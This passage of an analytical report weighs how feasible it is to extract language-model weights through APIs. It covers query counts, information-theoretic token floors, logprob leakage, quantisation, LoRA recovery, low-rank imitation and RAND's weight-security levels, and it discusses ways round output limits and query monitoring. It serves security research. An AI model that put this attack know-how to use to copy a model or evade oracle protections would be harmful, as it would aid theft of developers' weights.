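Progress on attention, normalisation and residual connections has similar limits. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes its setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. The complete blocks that Zheng and colleagues recovered had random weights, and Lin and colleagues' attack on several blocks used 128-bit arithmetic. Production models may also contain other kinds of layers, such as a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward layers. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of published attacks includes none on a mixture of experts.

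Size remains a huge obstacle. The largest recovered block had 1,049,088 parameters, while each of LLaMA 65B's 80 blocks has about 800 million. The whole model is about 62,000 times as large as the recovered block. At the same rate of 0.26 queries per parameter, recovering it would take 17 billion queries, each returning a complete output vector.

Depth may be a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulates attackers who infer weights from a chip's power consumption instead of an API. Even without noise, an accurate copy took 5,000 measurements for a network with 8 layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For a network with 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with depth, while the total number of weights had little effect. These figures don't carry over to API queries, but one cause of the growth does. Errors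 in the recovered layers distort the inputs that the attacker calculates for later ones.

Limited precision is less of a problem than it had seemed. Zheng and colleagues recovered BF16 blocks about as accurately as the rounding allowed, but each of their queries returned the block's full output vector. Commercial APIs return at most 20 logprobs per token, and some of the newest models return only text, so missing outputs now hinder an attacker more than rounded ones.

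### A floor on the number of tokens

Even a perfect method would need at least about 10¹² tokens of output to recover a model with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each. This estimate is a simple count that doesn't come from a published paper, and it assumes that the parameters can't be compressed. The parameters take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes, and each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits.

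At $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost about $10 million, which a government or a large competitor could afford. A thousand parallel streams, each producing 100 tokens per second, could generate the text in about four months. The number of tokens alone therefore doesn't rule out extraction.

10¹² tokens is only a lower bound, and it doesn't provide a way to recover the weights. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly predictable and carry far fewer than 17 bits. If the model samples its tokens at random, some of those bits come from the random draw rather than the weights. In the toy model that outputs "cat" 71 times in 100, the order in which "cat" and the other tokens appear contains no information about W.

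Logprobs and logits lower the floor.

| The API returns, at each position | Maximum bits | Minimum positions |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 17 | 10¹² |
| One token, plus 20 named tokens with 32-bit logprobs | 990 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| All logits, with the final layer already known | 131,000 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |

The last row assumes a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 16 bits per number. An attacker who already knows the final layer can learn nothing more from a full list of logits than the 8,192 numbers in the hidden vector.

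Some attacks come much closer than others to the minimum amount of information they need from the API. The 2016 attack on logistic regression achieves the minimum, which is one number per parameter. Zheng and colleagues' attack on their largest gated block received about 65 numbers per parameter. Ito and colleagues' attack, which used only labels, needed 5.3 billion queries for a network with about 14,000 parameters. With ten possible labels, those answers could carry about 20,000 times as many bits as the parameters hold, even at 64 bits each.

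A text-only API is more like the label-only case. If an attack on the trillion-parameter model exceeded its floor by the same factor, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens and cost $200 billion. This is only an illustration, because no such attack exists.

An attacker who only wants a working copy needs fewer bits. Models often still work reasonably well with 4 bits per parameter, which would lower the minimum to about 2.4 × 10¹¹ tokens. In the power-consumption simulations, recovering an approximate copy took orders of magnitude fewer measurements than recovering the exact weights.

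Copying a particular skill can take far less data still. Nie and colleagues' copy gained nearly all of the original's new skill from 2,000 written solutions. Even at 1,000 tokens each, those solutions would carry at most 34 million bits, while the original's 600 million parameters hold almost 10 billion bits. So little data was enough because the copy started from the same base model and lacked only what the fine-tuning had added.

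### Using quantised weights to find the missing matrix

Quantisation might help an attacker find the unknown matrix G, because it restricts the values that each entry of W can take.

Suppose that every entry of W in the four-token toy model is −1, 0 or 1. The recovered rows show that C's row is A's plus B's and that D's row is A's minus B's. If A and B both had nonzero entries in the same column, their sum or difference there would be 2 or −2, which the format doesn't allow. At least one of them must therefore have a 0 in each column. Since the outputs span two dimensions, A must have its only nonzero entry in one column and B in the other. This leaves eight matrices, which differ only in the order and signs of their columns.

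Carlini and colleagues expected only one matrix to fit the format. Reordering its columns or flipping their signs can give other matrices that also fit, but those differences are harmless.

The search becomes much harder when h is 4,096, because the attacker has to find thousands of combinations of the recovered columns in which all 32,000 entries take permitted values. This problem is NP-hard, and similar problems are the basis of a class of public-key cryptosystems. Quantisation formats also usually multiply their integers by scale factors, which would give the attacker more unknowns, and providers rarely quantise the final layer.

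Finding the original G would also have little benefit. It would make the recovered layer exact, but it would not recover any other layer. A working copy can use any G, as long as the rest of the copy produces hidden vectors to match.

### Fine-tuned versions of public models

If a company has fine-tuned a public model, the attacker already has nearly correct weights and only needs to find the changes, which may take few parameters to describe. A rank-16 LoRA update to an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 262,144 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix. The minimum amount of data the attacker needs falls in proportion.

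The attacker still needs a way to solve for these changes. The 2021 attack on text classifiers with public encoders worked well only when the developer had left the encoder unchanged.

A public base model also helps an attacker estimate the logits that an API hides. Nie and colleagues assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than ρ. Each hidden logit is then at most its value in the base model plus ρ, which may be a tighter limit than the lowest logit the API returns.

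In the three-token toy model, an API that returned only the logit of "cat" left the hidden tokens with up to 66.7% of the probability. Now suppose the attacker knows that the base model gives "dog" a logit of 0.5 and "fish" −1.5, and assumes that ρ is 1. The new upper limits are 1.5 and −0.5, so the hidden tokens can have at most

(e^1.5 + e^−0.5) / (e² + e^1.5 + e^−0.5) = 40.8%

of the probability.

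This bound depends on an assumption about ρ that the attacker can check for the tokens the API returns but not for the hidden ones. Nie and colleagues found that the assumption was reasonable after mild fine-tuning but failed after aggressive fine-tuning.

This route is useful against companies that build on open models. It offers little against a frontier model that its developer trained from scratch.

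### Learning a model from low-rank logits

Golowich and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn to imitate a language model. Their proof concerns a matrix with one row for each possible beginning of a text and one column for each combination of a continuation and a next token. For example, one entry could be the logit for "Paris" after the beginning "The capital of France" and the continuation "is a city called".

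For any single continuation, the final layer limits this matrix to rank h. With thousands of continuations, the final layer alone no longer guarantees a low rank, but researchers have found that matrices of this kind are close to low rank in many modern language models.

If the matrix had rank exactly d, then d numbers would summarise everything about the beginning of a text that matters for predicting what follows. A very simple model could then replace the original. It would store d numbers, multiply them by a matrix that depends on each new token, and use another matrix to turn the result into logits.

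The algorithm needs an API that returns the logits of all tokens for any text the attacker chooses. Samples of text alone would not be enough in the worst case, because even models of rank 2 can contain the "noisy parity" problem. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parity from random samples.

Golowich and colleagues tested how closely a real model fits the proof's assumption by measuring the matrix for OLMo2 1B, an open model, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations. The error of a rank-d approximation fell roughly in proportion to 1/d^0.1, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. The proof requires the error to fall much faster.

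The researchers also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on an eight-million-parameter model that generates children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and generated text about a baby bear that "still soundly looked down the newspaper". It had learned some grammar, but it was far from reproducing a frontier model.

### Extraction in weight-security frameworks

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a report on protecting AI model weights, after interviewing 32 experts. It lists 38 kinds of attack, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins. Five are specific to AI, including model extraction and model distillation. The experts' opinions on extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, and most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

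RAND defines five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Its measures against query attacks, called "Oracle Protection", begin at level 3 with limits on the number of queries from the same credentials. Level 4 adds small random changes to the outputs, such as noise in the logprobs. Level 5 requires every query to take the same time, so that attackers can't learn anything from response times. RAND considered its AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others.

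In the 2024 podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, from 80,000 Hours, Nevo thought the strongest argument against the feasibility of extraction was the amount of information in the weights, but didn't consider it conclusive. Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 4 would divide that amount by four, and copying only one of a model's eight experts would divide it by eight again. ChatGPT already produced at least 100 billion bits a day, so an attacker who secretly accounted for a tenth of its traffic could collect enough data in a couple of months.

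These assumptions give about 50 days for the trillion-parameter model, but they are generous. One is that every bit of text reveals a bit of information about the weights. Also, the experts in most such models are feed-forward layers that share attention layers, so a single expert out of eight would not work as a model on its own. Nevo acknowledged that making so many queries undetected would be hard.

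Traffic on this scale is also a problem for another of RAND's level 4 measures, a hardware limit on all data leaving the machines that hold the weights. RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, copying the trillion-parameter model would take 20 years. But by Nevo's estimate, ChatGPT's output would be about 46 times the limit. RAND allows a provider to keep copies of the weights at several protected sites, so the provider could divide the traffic among about 50 of them. An attacker could then query all the sites, so the limit protects much better against theft of the file than against extraction. The experts also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

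In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo also pointed to early GSM mobile phones as a reason for caution. Their authentication algorithm was supposed to protect a secret key from this kind of attack, whereas neural networks are not built to hide their weights. Extracting the key at first took 50,000 to 70,000 queries, but after a few more years of research it took only eight. This is good evidence that attacks can improve dramatically. But no improvement in method can recover a secret from less than the minimum amount of data needed to hold it. Researchers never had to do that with GSM, because the key had only 128 bits, which a few answers can easily hold.

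Extraction research has also advanced faster than its researchers expected. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that, like most people, they had considered such attacks impractical before 2024. In 2024 they saw no obvious way to get beyond one layer, but less than three years later Zheng and colleagues recovered complete blocks at 16-bit precision. Zheng and colleagues disclosed that generative AI contributed substantially to their work, so this kind of research may speed up further. Attackers may also be able to do more than published work shows, because they have good reason to keep successful methods secret.

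But these advances came in laboratories, while commercial APIs became more restrictive. In early 2024, an attacker could recover the final layer of OpenAI's ada through its API for $4, but that method no longer works. For now, anyone who wants a frontier model's full weights is much more likely to get them by stealing the file.

An intruder could also combine the two approaches by querying the model from inside the company's network, possibly faster and with less monitoring than a customer. If they could also send vectors directly into the model and read its internal outputs, they would have much the same access as the laboratory attackers, though by then they would probably be close to getting the weight file itself.
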